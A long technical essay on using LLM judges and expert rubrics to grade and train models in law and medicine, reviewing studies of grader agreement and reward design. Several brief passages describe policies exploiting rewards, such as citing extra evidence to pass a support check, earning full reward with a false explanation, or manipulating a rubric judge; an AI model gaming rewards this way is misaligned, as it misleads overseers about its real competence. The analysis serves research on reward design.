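Automated metrics perform poorly in law. Nagl cites a study of legal summaries in which experts' scores correlated with ROUGE at 0.13 to 0.21 and with BERTScore at 0.07. In another study of case law analyses, the model with the highest ROUGE score also had the highest rate of unsupported citations. These metrics reward answers for repeating the reference's phrases, so they penalise defensible alternatives that need different words.

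In the Bengali study, the lawyers rated GPT-4.1 Mini highest and Meta's Llama 3 lowest, but Llama 3 had the highest BERTScore and GPT-4.1 Mini the lowest. However, all four BERTScores lay between 0.684 and 0.690, so their ranking may mean little, and the reference texts were informal Facebook comments rather than exemplary answers. ROUGE scores were close to zero for every model, possibly because a common version of the software discards characters outside the Latin alphabet.

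### Judges that had the examiner's marking scheme

LLM judges did much better in studies that gave them a detailed rubric for the particular exam. In *Grading Machines* (2026), Kevin Cope and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 205 students' answers from four final exams at American law schools. According to Nagl, GPT-5's scores correlated with the professors' at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric, and at 0.66 to 0.80 when it had only an open prompt.

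Asking GPT-5 to score each element of the rubric separately did not improve the results. Neither did asking it to compare pairs of answers using the rubric, although comparison had worked far better than scoring for Yang and colleagues' lawyers. When the researchers reviewed the largest disagreements, they found mistakes by both the professor and the model. A professor also regraded one question, and the two human gradings were closer to each other than to GPT-5's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

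*GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger et al., 2026) tested which expert material brings models' grades closer to human grades. It had 27 models grade two sets of German students' work, first with minimal instructions and then with a marking scheme, a sample solution or both. The public-law set contained 16 answers, each written in five hours, to a case about a city's ban on feeding pigeons. The criminal-law set contained 71 take-home answers that were more than four times as long on average. The table gives each model's agreement with the human grades as a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

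| Model and exam | Minimal instructions | Scheme | Solution | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, public law | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5, criminal law | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, public law | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, criminal law | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.1, public law | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.1, criminal law | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

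The marking scheme helped GPT-5 and Gemini more than the sample solution did. A sample solution describes one excellent answer but doesn't specify how many points each step is worth. With both documents, GPT-5 matched the 0.91 agreement between the public-law instructor and assistants who had used the same scheme. An earlier attempt to grade the criminal-law answers, with older models and neither document, produced correlations near zero.

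The 0.91 comes from sixteen answers to a single case, and the instructor who graded them had also written the scheme and the solution. In criminal law, research assistants had graded the answers before a legal expert wrote the scheme from the instructor's guidance, so the scheme's weights may differ from those the assistants used. The longer, more open-ended answers may also have been harder to grade. GPT-5.1 did worse with either document than with neither, so a developer can't assume expert material will help a particular judge without checking its grades against human ones.

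Combining judges helped in public law, where the median grade of three large open models agreed with the instructor at 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the best of the three alone. The models' errors must have been at least partly independent, unlike many of the errors that LLM judges made on HealthBench.

Legal Research Bench, a set of 413 research questions, comes closer to lawyers' daily work. Attorneys wrote yes-or-no criteria for each answer. Nagl reports that LLM judges from three companies agreed with the majority verdict of three attorneys at a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73, while the attorneys agreed with one another at 0.64. The higher kappa doesn't show that the judges grade better than an attorney, because a majority verdict is more reliable than a single attorney's and therefore easier to agree with.

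Suppose that half the criteria are met, and that each attorney independently marks each criterion correctly 90 percent of the time. Two attorneys then agree 82 percent of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.64. The majority of three is correct 97 percent of the time, and a fourth, equally accurate attorney would agree with that majority at a kappa of about 0.76. On these assumptions, the LLM judges would be about 88 percent accurate, slightly below an attorney. That is still a good result, and much better than any in the Polish exam.

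In each of these successes, lawyers had written the criteria or marking scheme for the specific task. This takes time. Nagl cites PLawBench, a Chinese benchmark of legal practice, whose experts spent about three hours on each question and its rubric. A judge that uses a rubric can also still be manipulated by the text it grades.

### How far lawyers agree with one another

Human graders are less reliable than a single official grade makes them appear. In a 1968 study by Stephen Klein and Frederick Hart, seventeen American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. According to Nagl, the reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58. Roughly speaking, 58 percent of the variation in one professor's grades reflected differences between essays that professors in general would recognise, and the rest came from the individual professor. In BenGER, three reviewers who graded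 independently had a single-rater reliability of 0.63.

Averaging several graders helps a great deal. If their errors are independent, the standard formula for the reliability of an average of k graders is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one. With r = 0.58, two professors reach 0.73, three reach 0.81 and seventeen reach 0.96, which is the figure that Nagl reports for the average of all seventeen.

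In a German study, fifteen or sixteen people graded each of fifteen practice exams with a model solution but no marking scheme. The highest and lowest grades for the same exam were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18 where 4 is a pass. Two graders picked at random would disagree less, by about two points on average if the grades followed a normal distribution. A marking scheme can reduce the disagreement. In the study that produced the pigeon exam, the spread was 5.25 points in the group without a scheme and 2.94 points in the group with one.

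Human grades also reflect factors that should not affect them. Studies that Nagl cites found higher grades for longer answers, legible handwriting and legal jargon. They also found that grades differed by gender and by the origin of the candidate's name. An LLM judge given typed, anonymous text avoids some of these influences, but LLM judges also tend to favour long answers.

The 1968 professors' grades had a reliability of 0.58, so even a grader that gave each answer the average of all law professors' grades for it would correlate with one professor's grades at only 0.76, the square root of 0.58. GPT-5 did better than that on all four American exams. The professors there may have graded more consistently than those in 1968, because they had rubrics. GPT-5 also had the rubric of the professor whose grades it was predicting, so it could reproduce that professor's personal standard. German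 law allows examiners to set their own standards as long as they apply them equally to every script. But if one lawyer's grades were used as the reward, that lawyer's standard would shape every answer the trained model gives, and agreement with that lawyer is no evidence that other lawyers would approve.

### From a correlation to a single grade

Automated grades can correlate highly with examiners' grades and still be wrong for individual scripts. A constant error doesn't affect the correlation but can turn a fail into a pass, though a small sample of human grades would reveal it. Errors that vary from script to script are harder to remove.

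The grades in the German public-law exam had a standard deviation of 3.9 points. With a correlation of 0.78, the lower end of the American results, predictions of such grades would have a typical error of about 2.5 points, even after correction for any constant bias. If the errors are normally distributed, about one script in three would be off by more than that. With a correlation of 0.93, the typical error would be 1.4 points, which could still change whether a candidate near the pass mark passes.

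These figures probably overstate how well an LLM judge would work as a reward, because the students in an exam range from very weak to very good. A policy's answers to one question usually differ much less in quality, so the same grading errors distort their ranking more. Suppose the judge's score equals the professor's score plus a random error. If the policy's answers vary a third as much as the students' did, a correlation of 0.93 falls to 0.64, and one of 0.78 falls to 0.38. Testing how well a judge would work in training would require lawyers to grade several answers from the same policy to the same question.

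## Training on checkable medical answers without expert feedback

A developer can avoid many of these grading errors by training on questions that have a known answer, and this works on medical exams. In *Clinical-R1*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on MedQA questions, rewarding it for choosing the right option and following a set format. Its accuracy rose from 42.0 to 50.4 percent on unseen MedQA questions, and from 46.8 to 49.9 percent on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions not used in training. On the harder MedXpertQA, it rose from 10.5 to 12.6 percent, but guessing would score 10 percent because each question has ten options.

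HuatuoGPT-o1 (2024) and Med-RLVR (2025) were early attempts to bring this method from mathematics to medicine. They scored single answers to questions that already contained the relevant facts. By 2026, developers were training models on whole consultations, in which the model must ask for the facts. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 invented cases, each with a simulated patient and a known diagnosis. On AgentClinic, an outside test with its own simulated patients, diagnostic accuracy on cases from real hospital records rose from 53.5 to 60.0 percent. On a second outside test, CRAFT-MD, accuracy in consultations that end with a free-text diagnosis rose from 58.1 to 62.8 percent, but neither gain was statistically significant.

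In a blinded comparison on 97 clinician-designed cases, board-certified physicians preferred the trained model 87.6 percent of the time and the original model 10.3 percent. No clinician had graded a consultation during training. This is good evidence that a model can improve by physicians' standards without their feedback, although the reward in this study was based on much more than an answer key.

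### How the checks work

The grading program has to find the model's answer before comparing it with the exam key, so the developer tells the model to put its reasoning in one marked section and its answer in another. The developer usually also gives some credit for following this format.

Many clinical questions have no list of options, so the program has to compare the names of diseases, drugs or tests. It needs to recognise synonyms, or it will mark "heart attack" wrong when the answer key has "myocardial infarction". In *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), clinicians listed the alternative diagnoses that should count as correct in each case.

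Another check tests whether the evidence a policy cites supports its claims. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) combines this check with a score for the final answer, so a correct answer earns much more when its reasoning is supported. A policy could exploit the check by citing many pieces of evidence for every claim, which raises the chance that at least one of them fits. *MedAgent-R1* adds a term based on a retrieval budget to discourage this.

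The most elaborate check uses a simulated patient. One model plays the patient from a written case, while the policy asks questions and submits a diagnosis, which is compared with the one in the case. In an example from Liévin and colleagues, a 33-year-old woman has swollen lips caused by lisinopril, a blood pressure drug she started taking two weeks ago. The simulated patient mentions only "a blood pressure pill" unless the policy asks for its name. A policy that never asks is more likely to diagnose an allergy and lose reward, so checking the diagnosis can also teach the policy to ask.

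These cases contain much less of physicians' earlier work than exam keys do. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them using a published collection of symptoms and diseases, and a model checked them for clinical errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro then graded the consultations against the cases on 26 scales. Management counted for three ninths of the main score, diagnosis for two ninths, and history-taking, communication, documentation and style for one ninth each. The known diagnosis made part of this grading easier to get right, but most of it still depended on an LLM judge.

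### A bonus for structured reasoning

Gu and colleagues wanted to reward sound reasoning as well as correct answers, without any human annotation during training. Their formula is

reward = 10 × accuracy + clinical reasoning + 0.5 × consistency

Accuracy is scored 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise. Clinical reasoning is scored 1 if the answer has the required sections, including separate intuitive and analytical passages, and 1.5 if the conclusion also refers back to the reasoning. Consistency is the share of the text that is on task, which discourages the policy from switching to another language. The maximum is 12.

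A wrong answer with perfect structure earns only 2 points, so structure can't make up for a wrong choice. But once the policy has learned to answer a question correctly, the small bonuses strongly affect training. Suppose it writes five correct, well-formatted answers, and only two have conclusions that refer back to the reasoning. Those two earn 12 points and the other three earn 11.5. GRPO rescales these rewards into advantages of +1.22 and −0.82, the same as if two answers had been right and three wrong. If the reward depended only on an answer key, all five answers would score the same, and the policy would learn nothing from this question.

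The table shows the MedQA results. Two of the models were first trained to imitate reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. LLM judges counted the claims.

| Training | Accuracy | Accurate claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 6.38 | 0.69 |
| Answer key and format | 50.4% | 6.85 | 1.21 |
| Reasoning bonus | 52.4% | 9.28 | 1.06 |
| Imitation, then answer key and format | 51.1% | 11.09 | 0.81 |
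| Imitation, then reasoning bonus | 53.1% | 12.95 | 0.76 |

With training on the answer key, the policy got better at choosing options but not at supporting what it wrote. Unsupported claims rose by three quarters, while accurate ones barely increased. The bonus helped without reducing accuracy. On the unseen MedMCQA questions, the model trained with the bonus scored 55.1 percent, compared with 49.9 percent for the model rewarded only on the answer key and format.

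All four trained models still made more unsupported claims per answer than the original model, partly because they made more claims of every kind. The original made about 0.11 unsupported claims for each accurate one, as did the model trained with the bonus alone. The model that had first imitated DeepSeek-R1 made 0.06.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians need to confirm these counts. The bonus depends on the form of the reasoning, and a program can't determine from the form whether the reasoning is true. On the warfarin question, an answer could earn all 12 points by picking C, giving a false explanation of the interaction and repeating that explanation in the conclusion.

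### Rewarding the questions and tests as well as the diagnosis

A doctor can reach the right diagnosis by luck, or even after skipping questions that would have mattered for a similar patient. Fang and colleagues tried to measure how often models do this. Thirty-five clinicians wrote 333 cases, each with a simulated patient, a list of topics the doctor must ask about, and a list of required actions, such as ordering a blood test or making a referral. The median case has four topics and five actions.

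Claude Opus 5, the best of 31 models, reached the right diagnosis in 90.7 percent of cases. It completed all the required actions in 44.1 percent and met every requirement in only 29.4 percent. If the reward depended only on diagnosis, most of its incomplete consultations would receive full reward.

To see whether a fuller reward helps, Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, another small Alibaba model. It first imitated 1,235 consultations in which stronger models had met every requirement. They then ran GRPO twice from that point, with two different rewards:

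diagnosis-only reward = D

fuller reward = (2D + W + A + H) / 5

D is 1 if the diagnosis is right, W is 1 if the policy completed every required action, and A is 1 if the details of its actions met the clinicians' constraints. H is the share of required topics that the policy asked about, as judged by an LLM. Under the fuller reward, a consultation that reaches the right diagnosis but fails every other check earns 0.4, and one that passes every other check but reaches the wrong diagnosis earns 0.6.

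| Stage | Right diagnosis | All required actions | Required topics asked about | Everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26% | 3% | 39.7% | 0% |
| After imitation | 39% | 33% | 77.5% | 8% |
| Then diagnosis-only reward | 44% | 32% | 76.8% | 10% |
| Then fuller reward | 42% | 32% | 73.1% | 6% |

Neither the diagnosis-only reward nor the fuller reward taught the policy to ask about more topics or complete more of the required actions, but the experiment was too small to be conclusive. The results are from step 30 of a planned 315, before the policy had made one full pass through the 283 training cases. With 50 test cases and one attempt at each, a difference of two points is a single case. Compared with the model after imitation, the change in the last column could be anywhere from −7 to +12 points for the diagnosis-only reward, and from −11 to +7 for the fuller one.

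Imitation made a much larger difference, and the clinicians' requirements contributed by determining which consultations the model copied. A list of requirements can therefore help select examples even if it has not yet proved useful as a reward.

Meeting the requirements did not guarantee a good consultation, either. In one case of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, the trained Qwen model passed every check but produced garbled statements and, when it ran out of steps, recorded a vague diagnosis with high confidence. Thirty clinicians rated how realistic the simulated patients were, but no clinician rated the trained models.

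### One score at the end or credit for each question

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, built simpler cases in which they could calculate the ideal behaviour exactly. A program holds a patient's hidden condition and a set of findings, each present or absent. The policy, a small version of MedGemma, can ask about one finding at a time and must eventually choose an action. Its reward is

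reward = value of the action for that patient − 0.03 × number of questions

In one case of abdominal pain, the patient needs emergency treatment. The ideal policy asks four questions, chooses that treatment and earns 0.95 − 0.12 = 0.83. The policy trained on this reward most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital, which earned 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17.

GRPO spreads the final score over the whole dialogue, so a useful question and a wasted one get the same credit. Murphy and Saenz therefore tried a dense reward, which adds credit for each question that reduces uncertainty about the hidden condition. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when the condition is certain and highest when all the possibilities are equally likely. *FaithMed* (2026) applies a related idea to written reasoning by giving each step its own advantage in addition to the one for the final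 answer.

The table gives results for diagnosing chest and abdominal pain, averaged over three training runs per reward. All scores use the original formula, without the extra credit. The last column is the share of moderate-risk cases in which at least one of twelve attempts came within 0.03 of the ideal score.

| Training | Average score | High-risk cases | Questions asked | Moderate-risk cases with a near-ideal attempt |
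|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 | 26% |
| Outcome only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 | 38% |
| Outcome and information | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 | 67% |

The outcome-only reward raised the average score but trained the policy to ask fewer questions, although the ideal policy asks about 3.9. The dense reward did better, with the most convincing evidence coming from the 35 moderate-risk cases. The high-risk figures come from only two patients, too few to support a firm conclusion.

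Dense credit also needs tuning. In a second task, adjusting the dose of a blood thinner, a useful question reduced entropy by about 0.33. With a multiplier of 0.03, the credit for that question was 0.01, less than the 0.03 penalty for asking, and the policy asked 1.2 questions on average, compared with an ideal of about 2.8. With a multiplier of 0.1, the credit just covered the penalty and the policy asked 2.7. With 0.2, the credit could exceed the penalty even if the answer made no difference to the treatment, and the policy asked 4.1. Asking close to the ideal number didn't raise the average score in this task, where even the ideal policy gains little from asking.

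In the third task, deciding whether to renew a prescription, further training undid useful behavior the model had already learned. After imitating ideal dialogues, the model asked 2.8 questions on average. Outcome-only training cut this to 1.3 and raised the average score from 0.318 to 0.431, but the score on the seven high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032. The dense reward did little better, with 1.6 questions and a high-risk score of 0.043. Each result comes from one training run.

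The ideal policy is by definition the one that scores highest under the outcome-only formula, so these failures reflect training that didn't find it rather than something missing from the reward. Dropping a question avoids a 0.03 penalty in every case, whereas asking it helps only in some cases, and only if the policy can use the answer. Part of what looks like a loss of expert judgment may therefore be a weakness of the training method.

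Experts can still help with that weakness by supplying examples of rare emergencies. Murphy and Saenz first trained a model on ideal dialogues with all the high-risk patients removed. It never chose emergency treatment, so GRPO had no successful attempt to reinforce. When they kept 30 percent of the high-risk dialogues, the model sometimes chose it. Training with the dense reward then raised the score on 14 high-risk patients from −0.285 to 0.092, but near-ideal attempts became rare, and the average score over all patients fell from 0.337 to 0.236.

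The researchers chose the values of the actions themselves, and no clinical expert had validated them. Clinicians have not reviewed the trained models' dialogues, though Murphy and Saenz plan a blinded review.

### When several treatments are defensible

Unlike a simulated patient with one correct diagnosis, a real patient may have several reasonable treatments. In *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) therefore treat verifiability as a matter of degree, depending on how reliably and unambiguously one can determine whether an answer meets a clinical criterion. A program can check with certainty whether a policy recommended a treatment before running out of turns. It is less clear-cut whether the treatment matches the one in the patient's record, because two drug combinations may be equivalent.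 Deciding whether the reasoning fits the evidence is largely a matter of judgment.

Their environment uses the records of 950 colon cancer patients at the University of California, San Francisco. The policy sees a one-line summary, has five turns to request information, and must recommend a first treatment. GPT-5.2 then compares its work with the treating oncologist's documented decision and gives three scores from 0 to 5:

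reward = (information + treatment + reasoning) / 15 − 0.2 if there was a format error − 0.4 if there was no recommendation

The judge's instructions allow substantial credit for a treatment equivalent to the one in the record. CAPOX and FOLFOX, for example, both contain oxaliplatin, but CAPOX replaces an infusion of a second drug with tablets. If the policy chooses the one that isn't in the record, it loses a little credit unless it justifies the choice.

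Adding the three scores hides differences between them, because an attempt with good questions and a poor treatment can earn the same total as one with poor questions and a good treatment. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried GDPO, a variant of GRPO that rescales the three scores separately within the group before adding them. On 142 test patients, GRPO raised the average reward of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, from 0.339 to 0.571, and GDPO raised it to 0.609. GPT-5.2 itself scored 0.512 as a policy. About two thirds of the trained model's lead over GPT-5.2 comes from the penalty for not finishing, since GPT-5.2 failed to make a recommendation in 17 percent of attempts, compared with 1 percent for the trained model.

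Four oncologists also worked through 34 of the test cases under the same rules.

| | Reward | Information | Treatment | Reasoning | Requests per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologists | 0.573 | 3.00 | 2.91 | 2.68 | 9.4 |
| Llama trained with GDPO | 0.600 | 2.93 | 3.38 | 2.80 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.544 | 2.97 | 2.95 | 3.00 | 37.8 |

The difference of 0.027 between the trained model and the oncologists is too small to mean much with 34 cases. If the oncologists' rewards varied as much between cases as the model's did, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.03.

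The oncologists' treatment score is more informative. They averaged only 2.91 out of 5 when graded against another oncologist's documented choice. Some of the shortfall may come from gaps in the records or mistakes by the judge, but some probably reflects legitimate disagreement. The model was trained on 665 other patients at the same centre, so it may have scored higher by learning how oncologists there tend to prescribe. That would make it better at predicting the documented choice without making its treatments better for patients.

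GPT-5.2 also extracted the documented decisions from the clinical notes, organised the patients' records, and supplied the scores in both training and testing, so any consistent error it made could affect both. The oncologists took the test but did not grade the models' recommendations.

### Rules nobody has written yet

Some of what these models failed to learn could be written into a better rule. Oncologists reviewed 100 consultations by the Gemini model that Liévin and colleagues trained, and noticed that it often asked several questions in one turn, which could overwhelm a patient who has just learned that she may have cancer. A program can count questions, so this problem is easy to penalise once somebody has pointed it out. The researchers had already dealt with a similar problem by deducting points after 30 turns, because the model otherwise went through exhaustive lists of symptoms.

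Writing a rule into the reward doesn't guarantee that the policy will learn it. The reward in that study penalised missed danger signs in cases where patients hid or played down their symptoms. On new cases of this kind, the share with a missed danger sign fell from 45.5 to 31.5 percent after training, as measured by the same grading system that supplied the reward. The share in which the model underestimated the urgency did not improve (4.0 percent before training and 4.5 percent after). Cases with hidden or played-down symptoms made up only 2 percent of the training mixture, so adding more might help.

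Other judgments are much harder to state as a rule. Oxaliplatin can damage the nerves in the hands, and a violinist with colon cancer might accept a slightly higher risk of relapse to avoid that. An oncologist can help her weigh the two risks by talking with her, but no study here has a rule for doing so, and a record of what another oncologist prescribed to another patient is a poor substitute. Murphy and Saenz propose using fixed checks for matters such as doses and drug interactions, and human preferences for communication, uncertainty and decisions that depend on what the patient wants.

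These studies can't establish how much a model loses when nobody supplies that second kind of judgment. To measure it, researchers would have to train one model on the best rules available and another on the same rules plus physicians' verdicts, then have different physicians compare the two blind. Of the training experiments described here, only the one by Liévin and colleagues reports clinicians' evaluations of the trained model. The clinicians preferred it to the model it started from, which is evidence that the training helped but doesn't show how much more physicians' feedback would have added.

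## Training with clinicians' criteria and with machine-written ones

One way to measure what physicians add is to train the same model on the same questions and change only who writes the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues ran the first such test in 2025. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on HealthBench conversations and varied what they gave the judge for rating answers. The table shows each trained model's score on the 1,000 conversations held out of training.

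| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers, with no reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model's rubrics did 3.9 points better when it had the reference answer while writing them. Physicians' rubrics did 2.8 points better than the model's rubrics written without the reference answer, and 1.1 points worse than those written with it.

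These differences are small, and the scores have no error bars. If scores on single conversations have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is a guess, the average over 1,000 conversations has a standard error of about 1 point. Training adds more noise. Apparently the same recipe, in which OpenAI's small model o3-mini writes rubrics from reference answers, scored 35.9 in one comparison and 37.2 in another. So the 1.1-point difference between the physicians' rubrics and the best machine-written ones could easily be chance. The 2.8-point advantage over reference-free rubrics is more likely to be real, but it depends on which model writes the reference-free rubrics. The policy scored 34.2 when GPT-4o wrote them, almost the same as with the physicians' rubrics, and between 31.1 and 32.7 when five other models did. These runs had slightly more training data.

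The best rubrics in the table also relied on expert work, because clinicians had written HealthBench's ideal answers. An example from another set of questions in the same work shows what a reference answer can add. A 65 kg man has dangerously acidic blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents. The reference answer includes this calculation but recommends starting with only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The model that wrote the rubric made "about 150" an essential criterion, but without the reference answer it might well have rewarded 780.

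On this evidence, a model can turn a physician's answer into criteria about as well as physicians can write them, at least as measured by HealthBench scores, but someone still has to know that 780 is the wrong dose.

Models may be worse at listing errors to avoid. Removing the machine-written pitfall criteria left the score unchanged at 37.2. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that writing useful pitfall criteria requires anticipating how a model will fail, which often takes human intuition and domain expertise. They didn't test this by training on physician-written ones.

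### What physicians' edits added

*ClinAlign* describes the main attempt to involve clinicians in building a training reward. The project started with 103,575 questions from public collections. Each question came with answers from two models and a label, usually from an ordinary user, marking the better answer. GPT-5.1 picked out the 7,034 medical questions, and three physicians relabelled each pair of answers.

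The three physicians were unanimous on 55.2 percent of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed about 70 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.47 across all three. They agreed with the original lay labels 60 to 64 percent of the time. Physicians do judge medical answers differently from the public, but one physician's label matches another's only 6 to 10 percentage points more often than a lay label does, which is a good reason to use the majority label of three physicians.

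GPT-5.1 then drafted the rubrics for physicians to revise and audit, and about three quarters passed in the first round. The whole effort took 632.2 hours and cost $15,172.80 at $24 an hour, or 5.4 minutes and $2.16 per question. If those hours include the votes, each vote, revision or audit took about a minute on average. That is very little time to read two answers and check 7 to 20 criteria, so *ClinAlign* measures what quick edits achieve. By comparison, the legal experts behind PLawBench spent about three hours on each question.

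The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, usually for no more than about 20 steps. The model's score on HealthBench-Hard, the benchmark's 1,000 most difficult conversations, rose from 5.2 to 22.9 percent. A separate run on the unedited drafts achieved most of that gain without the physicians' edits. The last two columns of the table come from LLMEval-Med, a second medical benchmark.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench-Hard | All of HealthBench | Reasoning | Safety and ethics |
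|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts with physicians' edits | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Rubrics from general principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| The same, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

On HealthBench-Hard, the edits added 1.7 points, a tenth of the total gain. On the whole benchmark they added 4.1 points, about two fifths of the gain. These figures imply that the edits added almost 5 points on the 4,000 easier conversations. The reasoning score rose by 6.9 points. The safety score fell by 3.6, even though *ClinAlign* credits the physicians with making safety-critical behaviour more consistent. Without repeated runs, it is hard to know which of these differences would recur.

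The comparison isolates the effect of the edits, but not the physicians' full contribution. GPT-5.1 was given the answer most of the physicians preferred when it wrote its drafts, so even the run on unedited drafts used their judgment. *ClinAlign* has no run on drafts written without the votes, so the value of the votes is unknown.

The researchers also looked for patterns in the finished rubrics and, with physicians, condensed them into 119 principles. Under one principle, when only an examination or a test could settle the matter, the answer should state that limit, avoid a definite diagnosis, and offer a concrete, low-risk next step. For a new question, GPT-5.1 classifies the urgency, the uncertainty, the user's expertise and the task, looks up the matching principles, and turns them into specific criteria. This last step probably matters, because when Gunjal and colleagues applied one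 fixed list of generic criteria to every question, the policy did worse than with criteria written for each question.

On the same 7,034 questions, training with rubrics generated from the principles gave about the same HealthBench results as training with the individually edited ones. Adding 16,872 questions, whose rubrics no physician had read, raised the HealthBench-Hard score by another 2.8 points. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore gain more by having physicians agree on reusable principles than by having them edit every rubric. In this project, though, the principles came from rubrics that physicians had already edited one by one.

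### Pipelines that reuse earlier rubrics

*InfiMed-ORBIT* (Wang, Linus and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline, ORBIT, that needs no new expert labels. For each medical dialogue, a program finds the three most similar HealthBench conversations, along with other relevant criteria. DeepSeek-R1 uses these examples to write a new rubric, with instructions not to copy them. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Training on about 2,000 dialogues raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on HealthBench-Hard from 7.0 to 27.5, and training on 28,000 raised it to 37.3.

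ORBIT thus scored higher than *ClinAlign*, which used physician-edited rubrics, with less than a third as many questions. But ORBIT's example rubrics, or seeds, come from HealthBench's other 4,000 conversations, and physicians wrote them for the same project that produced the test. ORBIT's criteria are therefore modelled on the test's style, while *ClinAlign*'s came from a different group of physicians revising GPT-5.1's drafts. ORBIT also trained for hundreds of steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they depend on human-written seeds and leave generating seeds from scratch to future work. They report no run without seeds, so ORBIT is evidence that a model can extend physicians' criteria to new cases, but not that it can do without those criteria.

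The choice of model to write the criteria had a large effect on the policy's score. In a separate comparison with the same seeds, the score rose from 7.2 to 21.3 with criteria from Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 20.3 with DeepSeek-R1 and to only 10.0 with GPT-4.1. The 11-point gap between the best and worst writers is much larger than any gain from *ClinAlign*'s edits, so any estimate of what physicians add depends heavily on which model would otherwise write the criteria.

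### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric can stop being useful as the policy improves, because more answers meet all its criteria and GRPO has less to learn from. In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) train a rubric writer alongside the policy. For each question, the policy writes four answers and the rubric writer produces four rubrics. A judge scores every answer against every rubric, and each answer's reward is its average score.

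The rubric writer has its own reward, which is higher when its criteria separate the four answers, cover different aspects of quality, and resemble a fixed reference rubric. The reward is also higher when the policy can use the rubric to revise an answer into one that scores better on the reference rubric.

Ding and colleagues' "golden" reference rubrics are the ones HealthBench's experts wrote, according to the paper's appendix, so the experiment does include a comparison with expert criteria. All the reinforcement learning runs in the table started from a Qwen3-4B model that had first been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers. RaR-Medicine is a set of medical questions with machine-written rubrics, and FollowBench tests whether a model follows instructions.

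| Training | HealthBench-Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Imitation only | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Imitation, then physicians' fixed rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| Imitation, then changing rubrics with the reference | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| Imitation, then changing rubrics without it | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

Models trained with physicians' fixed rubrics scored 6 to 9 points lower than those trained with machine-written ones, even though the test itself consists of physicians' rubrics. This doesn't show that the small model that wrote the rubrics knew more medicine, because its rubrics had two other advantages. The rubric writer was rewarded for criteria that distinguish between the policy's current answers, which GRPO needs, whereas the physicians wrote their criteria to evaluate models in general. Averaging over four rubrics also reduces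 the effect of any single mistake by the judge. A fairer comparison would give the physicians' criteria the same advantages, for example by having physicians update them as the policy changed.

The gap was smaller with an 8-billion-parameter model, at 42.3 against 38.3. Training with the changing rubrics took 78 percent longer. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

The version without the reference rubrics comes closest to training without experts. Its rubric writer was given no physicians' criteria, although its instructions listed the five aspects of quality that HealthBench uses, such as accuracy and completeness. This version did well on HealthBench-Hard, but on RaR-Medicine and FollowBench its policy scored lower than it had after imitation. So did the policy trained on physicians' fixed rubrics. Only the version that used physicians' rubrics as a reference for changing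 ones improved on the original model on all three benchmarks. If that result holds up, the best use of expert criteria may be to guide machine-written ones.

### Changing the reward and the criteria together

In *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), medical professionals corrected machine-written rubrics in batches of 500. The corrected rubrics served as examples in the prompt for the next batch, and the process was repeated until 96.4 percent passed the experts' review. The resulting collection has about 50,000 examples.

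They also changed how the criteria combine:

reward = (core score + small bonus for excellence, capped at 1 + β) − λ × number of safety violations

Here λ is at least 1 + β, so one violation cancels even the highest possible score. With β = 0.2 and λ = 1.2, a perfect answer with one violation scores 0, no more than a safe answer that meets none of the criteria. Under this rule, an answer that told the woman on warfarin to stop taking it could no longer score almost as well as one that left out a blood test.

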